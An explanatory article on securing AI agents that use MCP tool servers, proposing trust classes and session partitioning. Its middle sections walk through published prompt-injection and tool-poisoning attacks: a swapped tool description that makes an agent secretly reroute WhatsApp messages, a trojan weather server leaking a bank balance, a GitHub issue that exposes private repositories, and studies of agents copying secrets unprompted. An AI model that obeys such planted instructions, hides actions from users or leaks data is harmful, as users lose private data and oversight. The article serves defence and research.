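# Trust classes and separate sessions for AI agents that call external tools

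## How an agent reaches external tools and what a session contains

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and acts on other software, such as by searching a mailbox, looking up a customer or issuing a refund. The model itself only reads and produces text. An application called the host runs the model, connects to outside programs called tool servers, and carries out the actions the model proposes. Some tool servers run on the user's machine and others on the internet. Each offers the agent functions to call, known as tools, and the data those functions return.

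Hosts and tool servers commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

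An agent with several tool servers usually reads everything they return in one context. Text that a stranger put on a web page can therefore affect what the agent does with salary figures and customer addresses in the same context. To limit the damage, the operator gives each tool server a trust class, a recorded category that fixes what data the server may receive, how far the agent may rely on its output and what the server may change. The operator also divides the agent's work into sessions that share context, credentials and memory only through a controlled exchange. This is called session partitioning.

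A small company serves as the running example. Its staff use one agent with six tool servers:

- mail
- customer records
- payroll
- payments
- web search
- a PDF converter, which an outside firm runs

### One tool call from start to finish

When an employee asks the agent for a customer's delivery address, the host has to find out which tools exist before the model can propose anything. The host runs a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The host reaches remote servers over the web and typically starts local ones as programs on the same machine. The current revision of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, has no opening handshake. A client may first ask what the server supports, but it can also send its request without asking, because every request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

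The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a catalogue of its tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. An entry may also include annotations about the tool's behaviour and a second schema for its output. The host then places the catalogue in the context (all the text the model reads at a given moment), alongside the employee's question and the host's own instructions. The model therefore reads text from the makers of six servers before any tool is called.

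The model uses the tool descriptions to pick a suitable tool, say `find_customer`, and proposes a call by producing a short structured text with the tool's name and the customer's name as its argument. The model has no network connection of its own, so the host decides whether to make the call. If the host accepts, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the same name and arguments, along with any credentials the server requires. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the client show the user the arguments before sending them, so that private data is not sent unnoticed. A host can omit both safeguards and still conform to the protocol.

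The server runs the function and returns a result, which may contain text, images, audio, links or structured data. The host adds the result to the context, and the model reads it and either answers the employee or proposes another call. The specification recommends that clients also pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again, so these messages add more server-written text to the context. A server can also request more input, such as a user name, which the client collects before repeating the call.

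An output schema limits the form of a tool's result but very little of its meaning. If the schema requires a text field for an address, a street and house number will pass the check, but so will a sentence that tells the model to do something else.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. The host is also responsible for combining context from all its clients, so the separation between servers ends in the model's context, where their texts are brought together. As a result, according to NSA, servers with no direct connection to each other can still receive information that the client shares freely among them.

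### Sessions and protocol sessions

A session is one context together with the tools, credentials, files and memory available to it. Any text in the context can influence the model's next proposal, and the tools and credentials determine what effects that proposal can have. Files and memory are part of the session because they carry text forward. If the agent writes a note on Monday and loads it on Thursday, whatever influenced the note can influence the model again. An employee who clears the chat window but keeps the agent's memory has therefore not started a new session.

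Until this year the protocol had its own, different kind of session. Under the previous revision, of November 2025, a client opened with a handshake. The server could answer with a session identifier, which the client then had to attach to every later request (Model Context Protocol project, 2026, release candidate notes). This session was a connection kept open between one client and one server. It held no record of what the model had read or which other servers the model could reach.

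A protocol session did not reliably match a conversation either. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that led to the removal of protocol sessions, compared how hosts had used them. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai had done the same until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, while web clients typically opened one per page load. A single ChatGPT conversation therefore ran across many protocol sessions, while many conversations in a desktop program could share one. Some of this evidence comes from developers' reports from late 2025, and particular products may have changed since. Server developers had mostly avoided using protocol sessions. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, classified by a language model, 90% did not refer to the session identifier in their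 application code, and 2.5% stored application data under it.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed both the handshake and the protocol session (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, a payments server could return an identifier when the model opens a batch of payments and require it for each payment the model adds. Servers that depend on protocol sessions can stay on the previous revision, and a host that supports both revisions will keep using the old one with them, so the older behaviour will persist for a while.

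The change removes a boundary that was never a dependable way to partition an agent's work, and it provides no replacement, so the host has to build its own. The Model Context Protocol project's May 2026 draft of the new revision states that an open connection or a running local server "is not a conversation or session", and that clients may mix unrelated requests on it. Two sessions with separate contexts may therefore share a server process. The draft forbids servers from inferring anything from earlier requests, but a careless or hostile server can still keep what it received from one session and return it to the other.

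A handle is visible text in the context, and Alexander expects handles to turn up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of subagents (agents to which the first agent delegates work). If a handle is copied into another session, it can be used there to open the same stored data. He recommends that the server check the caller's credentials against the handle on every call, but this works only if the two sessions hold different credentials. If a server has no login, the handle functions as a password, and Alexander recommends giving it at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime, though the protocol enforces neither.

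### How text from a tool can steer the agent

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. For example, an employee might ask for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message might ask the reader to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the model proposes to forward them, the injection has worked. The sender didn't need a password or a programming error in the usual sense.

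A database program can receive a command and the values to insert into it through separate channels, so a customer name that looks like a command is still treated as a name. A language model, however, receives the host's rules, the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the mail as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and runs the same computation over all of them. Hosts insert markers to show where a tool result begins and ends, and developers train models to give less weight to commands inside it. These measures help, but the markers are part of the same input, and the training makes a model less likely to follow such commands without guaranteeing that it won't. An attacker can therefore try different wordings until one succeeds.

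Even a better-trained model would still face the difficulty that it should sometimes follow instructions it finds in data. If an employee reasonably tells it to "do what Maria asks in her e-mail", the e-mail becomes a source of instructions. The model can't tell from the wording alone whether "please send me the March invoice" is a legitimate request or an attack. The answer depends on who wrote the sentence and what the employee wanted, and the model often has to guess both.

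The NSA warns that a model can mistake tool output for an executable prompt, and that injected text can spread when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. It advises operators to filter every output and treat it as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a component they have already vetted. Filtering catches some attacks, but a filter that looks for hidden instructions has to make much the same judgement about a text as the model does. The NSA describes security proxies for MCP as limited and still maturing.

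Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description. The host loads descriptions before any call, so a poisoned tool can influence the agent even if the agent never uses it. The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host can ignore annotations but not descriptions, because the model reads descriptions to choose its tools. Reviewing tools at installation gives only partial protection, since a server may change its list of tools later. The NSA reports that servers users have already approved can often change what they do without asking for approval again.

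A successful injection is dangerous because of the authority the agent holds. In computer security, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else has long been called a confused deputy. A stranger who writes to the example company has no access to payroll, but the agent does. If the stranger's message leads the agent to look up a salary and put it in a reply, the payroll server receives a well-formed request with a valid credential and grants it. The salary can therefore leave the company even when every server checks access correctly.

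Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term more narrowly. There, the deputy is an intermediary MCP server that connects to a third-party service, and a malicious client exploits the way the server handles logins to obtain authorization codes without the user's proper consent. Better login procedures can prevent this attack, but they don't help with the stranger's e-mail, because the login in that case was genuine.

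### Confidentiality and integrity

People who set up agents tend to ask whether they trust a server. Trust covers two questions: who may learn a piece of data (confidentiality) and who could have written or influenced it (integrity).

The answers differ sharply for the example company's mail server. The company runs the server and already keeps contracts and personnel matters on it, so the agent can send it confidential text without revealing anything new to the server's operator. This does not hold for outside recipients if the text is sent on to them. But the messages the server returns can come from anyone who knows an address at the company. Even a non-malicious, well-maintained server with no faults can deliver a stranger's instructions to the model word for word.

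Conversely, a central bank's public page of exchange rates may be reliable enough for converting an invoice, but there is no reason to send the bank a customer list to read the page. An e-mail in which a customer gives her bank details is difficult on both counts, because it is private and an outsider wrote it.

Controlling where an agent may send secrets and controlling whose words it may act on require different precautions. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, with public tools for public data and separate, controlled access to health or financial records. This protects confidentiality, but a health record could still contain text that is unsafe for a model to obey. For that risk, the NSA advises distrusting the output of even vetted components. If the example company put its mail server on a single list of trusted servers, the agent would be correctly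 allowed to send secrets there, but also wrongly allowed to act on whatever text the server returned.

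## How data and instructions cross from one tool server to another

At the example company, the agent can read a salary from the payroll server and send it to the outside firm that runs the PDF converter. The firm might cause this by planting instructions for the agent in its own server. A stranger might put the instructions in an e-mail, which the company's trustworthy mail server then delivers. The agent might also copy the salary into a document while doing what an employee asked, without any planted instructions. Each route needs a different defence. Careful vetting of the converter would not stop instructions in the stranger's e-mail, and even a perfect detector of planted instructions would miss the last case.

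### A malicious server steers calls to an honest one

A tool description from one server can contain instructions about another server's tools. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent had two servers. An honest one let it read and send WhatsApp messages, and one under the attacker's control offered a single tool that returned a random fact of the day. The attack ran as follows:

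1. The user installs the attacker's server and approves its tool, whose description is harmless at this point.
2. When the server starts for the second time, it supplies a new description for the same tool. The host loads it without telling the user that anything has changed.
3. The new description contains instructions for every outgoing WhatsApp message. The agent should replace the recipient with the attacker's number, supposedly a proxy, and append the user's recent chats, supposedly as proof of identity. It should not mention any of this to the user.
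4. The user asks the agent to send someone a message. The model proposes a call to the honest server's `send_message` tool, with the attacker's number and the chat history as arguments.
5. The host asks the user to confirm the call, the user agrees, and the honest server sends the message.

The user could review the call before it went out, as the MCP specification recommends, but the dialog showed only an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi". A long run of spaces pushed the chat history past the right edge of the text box, and the interface hid the scrollbar.

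The attack did not require the agent to call the fact-of-the-day tool. As Invariant Labs points out, isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the server contributed only text and the data left through WhatsApp itself. A host that asked for approval again whenever a tool's description changed would have exposed the switch in step 2.

In *Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025), by contrast, the data left through the attacker's own server. Croce and South set out to show how little skill such an attack takes. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to the sample weather server in the official MCP documentation. These lines created a tool that posts whatever it receives to a free web page the attacker can read, and a prompt template, which is a ready-made request that a server provides for the user to select. The template offered personalised weather advice. It instructed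 the model to check the user's bank balance so that it could recommend either a taxi or public transport, and then to submit the data, supposedly to improve the service.

One of the two researchers played the user. His setup included the weather server and a server for his own account at the British bank Monzo. After he selected the template, the model found the bank server's balance tool, called it, and passed the result to the attacker's tool along with his location and the time. The balance, £1,469.36, appeared on the attacker's page while the researcher read a normal weather forecast.

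The host, Claude Desktop, asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent out the balance, and the person running the demonstration accepted each time. The demonstration therefore proves that the path exists, but not how often real users would approve every call. Croce and South concede that a careful user might wonder why a weather service needs to send data to an outside address.

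*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP* tested agents connected to a compromised server that offered a covert logging tool. The agents called the tool of their own accord in 90.7% of 360 interactions. It captured all of the banking operations they carried out through another server. The paper describes this as a weakest-link property, meaning that the data an agent can reach is only as confidential as its least secure server allows. If the operator divides the agent's work into separate sessions, the weakest link is the least secure server in each session, so the confidentiality of payroll data no longer depends on an insecure converter in a different session.

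A poisoned tool description can also leak data without any suspicious extra call. Microsoft (2026) describes a finance team's agent that uses a company-approved outside server to check suppliers' bank details. An update to the server leaves the tool's name unchanged but adds a hidden instruction to its description. Following the instruction, the agent fetches the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarises them and attaches the summary to its next request as an additional argument, supposedly for a fraud check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary in the call the analyst expects, and the server returns a plausible answer. Microsoft presents this as a worked scenario and does not name any affected organisation.

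The example company's PDF converter is in much the same position. If its description later included a request for the payee's recent payments, supposedly to lay out an invoice correctly, the agent could fetch them from the payments server and send them to the converter. In a session with only the converter and the invoice, the agent couldn't fetch the payments. The converter would still receive the invoice, which it needs to create the PDF.

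A malicious server can steal data from the conversation itself, even when no other server is connected. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which a tool description tells the model to wait for a common phrase, such as "thank you", and then forward the whole conversation so far. The trigger can also be a pattern that suggests valuable data, such as an access key. This exposes anything an employee has typed or pasted into the session, so giving an untrusted server a separate session protects only the data kept out of that session.

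### An honest server returns text written by an attacker

Invariant Labs repeated its WhatsApp attack without a malicious server. The attacker needed only the target's phone number and sent an ordinary message containing similar instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, the WhatsApp server returned the message and the agent leaked the user's contacts. The wording from the first experiment failed until the message opened with characters that imitated the end of a record in the server's output, which made the instructions seem to be outside the message. Invariant Labs found the attack slightly harder without a malicious server and suggests that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

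In both experiments, the honest server held the private data and also sent it out. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows the same pattern with a single server. GitHub hosts developers' software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and propose changes to a project with the user's access rights.

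The researchers set up a user with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones, then filed an issue on the public one. According to Willison's commentary, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained in the issue that the project's author was not widely recognised. To fix this, they proposed reading the introductory file in each of the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author.

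The user asked the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories with the user's access rights, and wrote what it found into a proposed change to the Pacman project, where anyone could read it. The text included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

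Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that made this possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The three parts can come from separate servers or from a single one. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes an attack that uses separate systems. A customer writes in a support ticket that, to help with a bug, the agent should collect all the logs from the company's data warehouses and upload them to an outside address. The operator could stop this attack by keeping the ticket system, the warehouse or the upload channel out of the session. GitHub's server supplied all three parts, so the whole attack could have run in one session even if the operator had given every server its own.

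Invariant Labs and the NSA explain the failure differently. Invariant Labs calls it an architectural problem of agent systems, not a flaw in the server's code, and concludes that GitHub alone cannot repair it. The NSA attributes it to users giving the tools blanket access to public and private repositories instead of narrow access to particular ones. The two explanations are compatible. A credential that covered only the Pacman repository would have stopped this attack, but someone has to choose that credential for the task, and the server has no way to determine what the task is.

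Invariant Labs proposes a rule that allows an agent to access only one repository per session. A guard blocks any call that names a different repository from the earlier calls. Under this rule, the agent in the demonstration would have read the public issues but failed to open the private files. The rule separates two sets of data on the same server. It also prevents a developer from copying a fix from one repository to another in a single session.

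GitHub later added two protections of its own:

- Since August 2025 the remote version of its server has scanned the arguments of calls to public repositories and blocked those that contain an exposed secret, such as a password or an access key. Most users can override the block (GitHub (2025) describes the override as a deliberate choice). A scanner of this kind looks for credentials, so a salary or a plan to emigrate would probably pass.
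- In December GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode and switched on filtering of returned content by default. In lockdown mode the server shows the agent only those issues and comments in public repositories whose authors have permission to change the project, as GitHub explains in its documentation. This would have hidden the planted issue. It would also have hidden every genuine bug report from the public, which the user may well have wanted the agent to read.

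The example company's mail server also has all three parts of the trifecta by itself. Moving payroll into another session would keep salary data out of the session that reads strangers' e-mail, but the contracts in the mailbox would remain exposed until the company also separated reading from sending, or outsiders' messages from confidential ones.

### The agent copies secrets with no attacker involved

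Suppose a customer of the example company asks when her refund will arrive, and an employee tells the agent to answer her. The agent looks up the payment and pastes the full record into the reply, including another customer's account number from the same batch. Nobody has attacked the company, and the employee was allowed to make every tool call.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MCPHunt*, measured how often agents carry data from one tool server to another. They gave agents eight non-malicious servers, including a file system, a database, a browser and a command line. They planted marker secrets in files, database tables and web pages. These were invented strings, most of which looked like real access keys or passwords. If an agent read a marker and a later call carried the same string to another place, a program recorded a leak. Exact matching makes each detected leak easy to verify.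 Five models ran 147 tasks in several versions of the test environment, producing 3,615 traces (each a record of one run of one task).

Some tasks can't be done without copying the secret. An agent that receives the instruction "copy everything" to a new folder has to copy the password file too. Other tasks leave a choice, such as writing a handover document for a successor, which can mention that a password exists without quoting it. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks before running any of them. With GPT-5.4, markers crossed in 81.0% of the runs that required copying and in 13.5% of those that did not. They call the avoidable cases policy-violating and treat them as the measure of safety:

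| Model | Avoidable leaks, as a share of runs that did not require copying | Runs that produced the requested result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

The model that completed the most tasks also leaked the most, so a high completion rate is no sign of discretion.

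Whether copying is avoidable or required is partly a matter of judgement. In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database to match a staff directory on a web page. The agent also copied the page's access keys into the database. The study counted this as avoidable, though the request could reasonably be read as including the keys. In another task, the marker copied into a status report was an administrator's e-mail address, which is much less serious to leak than a password. Two outsiders later sorted the tasks independently and agreed with each other on 138 of the 147.

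The path the data took affected leakage more than the choice of AI model did. When GPT-5.4 moved information from a web page into local files or databases, avoidable leaks occurred in 66.7% of runs. The figure was 20.5% for scripts generated from configuration files and 2.6% for documents written from files. In a statistical comparison across all five AI models, the type of path alone accounted for 62.2% of the full statistical model's improvement in fit, and the choice of AI model alone accounted for 32.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that web pages lead to more leaks because they mix ordinary content with secrets. A database query can leave out the password column, but an agent that reads a page receives all of it and has to remove the secrets itself.

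More explicit prompts reduced the leaks in the study. With GPT-5.4, avoidable leaks fell from 13.9% with no privacy prompt to 8.1% with a general privacy reminder, 1.4% with a rule to redact named kinds of secret, and 0.3% with a detailed explanation that included examples of safe summaries. With the most detailed prompt, the agent still completed 80.5% of tasks, about as many as with no privacy prompt.

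The detailed prompt helped other models less. On one set of tasks, which included some that required copying, it cut leaks from 24.3% to 1.9% for GPT-5.4, from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. The general reminder had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of these tests included text meant to make the agent abandon its instructions, so GPT-5.4's good result doesn't indicate how well the same prompt would work against a planted e-mail.

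Li and colleagues also tested a taint guard, a program that records which sensitive values the agent has read and intervenes when a later call would write them somewhere else. The guard doesn't rely on the model to prevent leaks. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the web-page tasks in 39 pairs of runs, with and without the guard. The guard blocked 49 attempted writes, and the share of runs with a leak fell from 79.5% to 51.3%. Task completion hardly changed. The pilot was small, and the two sets of runs were done one after the other on slightly different versions of the test software.

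More than half of the guarded runs still leaked, although an earlier version of the paper reported that a simulated guard had reduced unsafe writes to zero for four of the five models. The latest version withdraws that claim because the researchers found nothing in their data or code that reproduces it. It instead reports an older set of guarded runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which 4.7% leaked, compared with 40.1% without the guard. But the guarded and unguarded sets were run three months apart, and most of the paired tasks were worded differently. The leaks in the guarded set all came from web-page tasks, where some secrets had arrived through a second web tool that the guard did not monitor. A guard needs a complete list of sources of sensitive data, which the example company would have to update whenever it added a server.

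The leak rates probably understate the problem, because the detector finds only exact copies. It would miss an agent that wrote "the password is the founder's birthday". A language model acting as judge checked a sample of 150 runs that the detector had marked as clean and found fragments or descriptions of secrets in 12. The researchers also wrote the tasks themselves and ran each one once per model and environment. None of the eight servers handled e-mail, which is how the example company is most likely to send something to the wrong person.

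Separate sessions could prevent some of these leaks. If one session looks up the refund and another writes to the customer, the second needs only the date and the amount, so the full record never enters its context. This would not work for many of the *MCPHunt* tasks, because the source and destination are folders on the same file server or the user has asked the agent to move the secret itself.

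### What each route needs and what a session boundary cuts

In the table, the route through an honest server takes up two rows, because a boundary between servers stops only one form of it.

| Route | What it needs in order to work | Link that a session boundary would cut | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious server steers calls to an honest one | A poisoned description or prompt template in the same context as private data or another server's tools, and a call that carries the data out | Between the malicious server's text and the other servers' data and tools | The malicious server can misuse whatever it receives for its own work |
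| An attacker's text arrives through an honest server, and other servers supply the data or the way out | Outsiders' text, private data and an outward channel in one session | Between the session that reads outsiders' text and the one that holds private data or can send it out | The text can still distort the results that the first session passes on |
| An attacker's text arrives through an honest server that also supplies the data and the way out | The same three elements, all on one server | None, if the boundary runs between servers. A boundary between sets of data on the server, such as one repository per session, cuts the link from the text to the private data | Private data in the same set as the attacker's text |
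| The agent copies secrets with no attacker involved | A readable secret, a less protected place the agent can write to, and a task that connects them | Between source and destination, if they are in different sessions | Copying within one session, and tasks that require the secret to cross |

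## How a tool server is given a trust class

The example company needs a record of how tool servers differ so it can decide which ones may share a session. A single rating from "untrusted" to "trusted" would have to cover both confidentiality and integrity, and the two can conflict.

A single trust number per server can't correctly set both whether the agent may send the server internal documents and whether it may act on what the server returns. The agent should be able to send documents to the mail server but not act on the e-mail it returns, which may come from strangers. It should be able to act on exchange rates from a central bank's page but not send the bank documents. Suppose each permission required a number above some threshold. If the mail server had the higher number, any threshold low enough for the agent to use the exchange rates would also let it act on strangers' e-mail. If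 the bank had the higher number, any threshold low enough for the agent to file a contract in the mailbox would also let it send the contract to the bank. If the numbers were equal, both mistakes would occur.

A server's trust class also depends on what the server can change. The payroll and payments servers both hold restricted data that only staff enter. Staff can correct a wrong payroll entry before payday, but a wrong payment has already left the company's account.

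The company therefore gives each server a trust class with three fields:

- Clearance is the most sensitive level of data that the agent may send to the server: 0 for public, 1 for internal and 2 for restricted.
- Integrity of output is T if only staff can write what the server returns, and U if outsiders can.
- Effect is R if the server only reads, W if it can change company data, and X if it can send data or money outside the company. If a server has several tools, the company records the most far-reaching effect among them.

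| Server | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1/U/X | Staff keep internal documents in it, anyone can write to it, and it sends messages to outsiders |
| Customer records | 1/U/W | Customers type into its free-text fields, and the agent can update the records |
| Payroll | 2/T/W | It holds salaries that only staff enter, and the agent can change them |
| Payments | 2/T/X | It holds bank details that only staff enter, and it sends money out |
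| Web search | 0/U/X | Anyone can publish a web page, and every query leaves the company |
| PDF converter | 0/U/X | An outside firm receives each document and controls what comes back |

Web search has effect X even though it changes nothing. If the agent searches for the notice period of a named employee, the search provider learns that the company may be about to dismiss her.

An invoice is internal because it contains a customer's name and prices, so the agent may not send it to the converter, which has clearance 0. The company can run its own converter and give it clearance 1, or it can approve an exception for invoices (a declassification).

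A server classed T still calls for some caution, because staff sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. If a payroll clerk copies a paragraph from a contractor's e-mail into a notes field, the payroll server will return an outsider's words despite being classed T. The payments server should be classed T only while it returns just the payments that staff entered. If it also listed incoming transfers, anyone who paid the company could write in the reference line, and the company would have to change the server's class to U.

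A server that nobody has examined yet starts at 0/U/X, the most cautious class.

### Clearance and the NSA's data zones

The clearance field corresponds to the data classification zones in the NSA's May 2026 guidance, which group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. At the example company, web search and the converter would be in the public zone, mail and customer records in the internal zone, and payroll and payments in the restricted zone.

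To make it harder for data to leave a zone, the NSA also recommends using a local server for private data whenever possible, and putting a filtering proxy or data-loss prevention software on outside connections, with a list of permitted addresses. A proxy could stop a faulty local converter from contacting an unknown address, but it would not stop the mail server from sending a salary to the wrong customer, because the company has to let that server send mail.

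In the same guidance, the NSA also places agents, plugins, models and users in different trust zones, and warns that a privileged back-end model should not blindly accept data from a user-facing plugin. That advice concerns integrity, and the two kinds of zone need not match. The customer records, for example, are internal data, but their text is untrusted. The NSA lets each organisation decide how many levels to use and what evidence justifies placing a server in one.

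### What a server's developer declares

The cheapest evidence comes with the server. Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach annotations to each tool in the catalogue that a server returns. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog, explain the four yes-or-no hints that describe a tool's behaviour:

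| Hint | Meaning if true | Value a host assumes if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | The host can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external entities, such as websites or outside people | True |

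The assumed values are deliberately pessimistic, much like a starting class of 0/U/X. But the hints don't map well onto the three fields. A web search tool can truthfully carry `readOnlyHint: true` and still send every query outside, so a read-only tool may have effect X. `openWorldHint` covers both where a tool reaches and what its output may bring back, which the trust class records separately as effect and integrity. It is also ambiguous, because "external" can mean outside the company network or outside the local machine. No hint covers clearance, and a developer could hardly supply one without knowing which data each customer considers restricted.

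Even a well-meaning developer can overlook that a tool returns text written by outsiders. A proposed change to GitHub's server added an explicit open-world hint to about 60 read-only tools because they return content that users write. Someone who checked only whether those tools changed anything would have missed that they return such content.

The larger difficulty is that an operator must already trust a server before relying on its annotations, so the annotations cannot establish that trust. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells hosts to believe annotations only from trusted servers, and the July 2026 revision lists no change to this. A malicious developer can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. When developers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust.

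If a developer marks a tool as destructive or open-world, the company can still use that hint to tighten the tool's class without further proof, because a false warning leads only to some unnecessary caution. A hint that would loosen the class needs independent support. Few hosts make such distinctions. According to Hungerford and colleagues, many servers have no annotations, most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust, and no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation at the time of their post.

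Several proposals would extend the vocabulary. The most relevant is SEP-1913, a formal proposal by developers at GitHub and OpenAI to add trust and sensitivity annotations to the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed it as a draft in April 2026. In the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub says it would let servers mark individual results as sensitive, private, open-world or possibly malicious, and name their source. A mailbox search could then return a colleague's message and a stranger's message with different marks, whereas a class for the whole server has to cover the worst case for both. An experimental library by kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, adds kinds of sensitive data, destinations and the severity of a tool's outcome. Together these come close to the three fields of a trust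 class, but the server would still supply the information used to decide how far to trust it.

### Registries and code review

A registry lists servers so that users and hosts can find them. The NSA recommends using registry software to enrol the servers an organisation has made available for internal use. It also warns that some programs look up tools by name across public registries and local modules, and that attackers have exploited this by publishing a tool under the same name as a legitimate one. The company should therefore attach a trust class to a particular server at a particular address. If it classified "the PDF converter" by name alone, another converter with the same name could inherit the class.

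A listing's value as evidence depends on the checks made before it was created. Microsoft describes an internal catalogue that admits a server only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews. The owner first declares what the server does, which categories of data it touches, how callers log in and where it runs. Reviewers compare the declaration with the server's manifest, check that its software dependencies are current, and look for passwords embedded in the code. They then connect to the server as a client would, probe it for prompt injection and tool poisoning, and verify that it contacts only approved addresses. After these reviews, a catalogue entry is good evidence of clearance and effect. Microsoft does not say how many faulty servers the process has stopped, and it describes parts of the surrounding system, such as the automatic detection of unknown servers, as goals.

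The NSA advises organisations that audit code to apply their strictest level of audit to MCP servers, and notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. A reviewer can establish which tools write data, which addresses the server contacts and whether it keeps copies of its input. Code review works best for a server that the company installs itself. With the outside firm's converter, the company cannot confirm that the firm runs the reviewed code, so it has to rely on a contract.

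The company can learn little about integrity from code review, since even a flawless mail server delivers strangers' messages. To fill in the integrity field, it has to trace each piece of text in the server's results back to the people who can write it. For customer records, this means asking the sales staff which details customers enter on the website.

### Numeric trust scores

Administrators like scores because software can update them after every call. Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* explains how the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of components for controlling agents, calculates one. The score ranges from 0 to 1,000 across five dimensions: competence, integrity, availability, predictability and transparency. A newcomer starts at 500 and counts as "trusted" from 700. A success adds 10 points, a partial success adds 5, a timeout subtracts 10 and a failure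 subtracts 20. The operator then sets a minimum score for each tool. In Microsoft's example, writing a file requires a score of 800, and tools without their own rule require 300.

These scores rate the agent that makes a call, so they help decide which agents may use a server, but they are not evidence about the server itself. "Integrity" in this scheme means that an agent does what it says. It does not indicate who could have written a piece of data.

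Applying the same method to servers would give misleading results. Suppose that every call either succeeds or fails, that a share *p* of them fail, and that each change counts in full towards the overall score. The average change per call is then

10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*,

which is positive whenever fewer than a third of the calls fail. Twenty successes in a row would lift a new server from 500 to "trusted". In Croce and South's demonstration, the weather server returned a normal forecast while the user's bank balance went to the attacker, so an automatic record would probably have counted the call as a success. A server that behaves well until it has collected enough points could then steal data with a high score. Success rates can reveal an unreliable server, but they carry little information about confidentiality.

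### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Unlike an annotation or a score, a signed statement can show who vouched for a server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a scheme in which a server publishes a signed clearance and the host verifies it before calling any tool. Metere, the preprint's sole author, works for Enclawed, which makes the system. The work began when Enclawed wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving it every tool those servers offer.

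The server places a small document at a fixed web address. The document contains the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, a digital signature, and the identifier of the key that produced the signature. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly this text. The signer and the verifier both first put the fields in a standard order, so that a difference in layout cannot invalidate a genuine signature.

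The host keeps a trust root, which is a list of the public keys it accepts and the clearance levels each key's holder may vouch for. The example company could include its own key, approved for levels 0 to 2, and a key for outside suppliers, approved for level 0 only. Enclawed's stricter edition locks this list as soon as it loads at startup, so nothing the agent reads later can lead it to add another key.

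When the host connects to a server, it fetches the document and makes eight checks, and it refuses the server at the first failure:

1. The document has a valid form and describes an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and a key identifier.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows this key to vouch for the stated clearance.
6. The signature matches the contents of the document.
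7. The clearance is at least as high as the host requires.
8. If the document lists permitted addresses, the server's address is among them.

The order of the checks determines which reason for a refusal appears in the log, and it lets the host reject a malformed document before doing any cryptography. Metere calls the order relevant to security, but it does not change which servers the host admits, because a server must pass every check.

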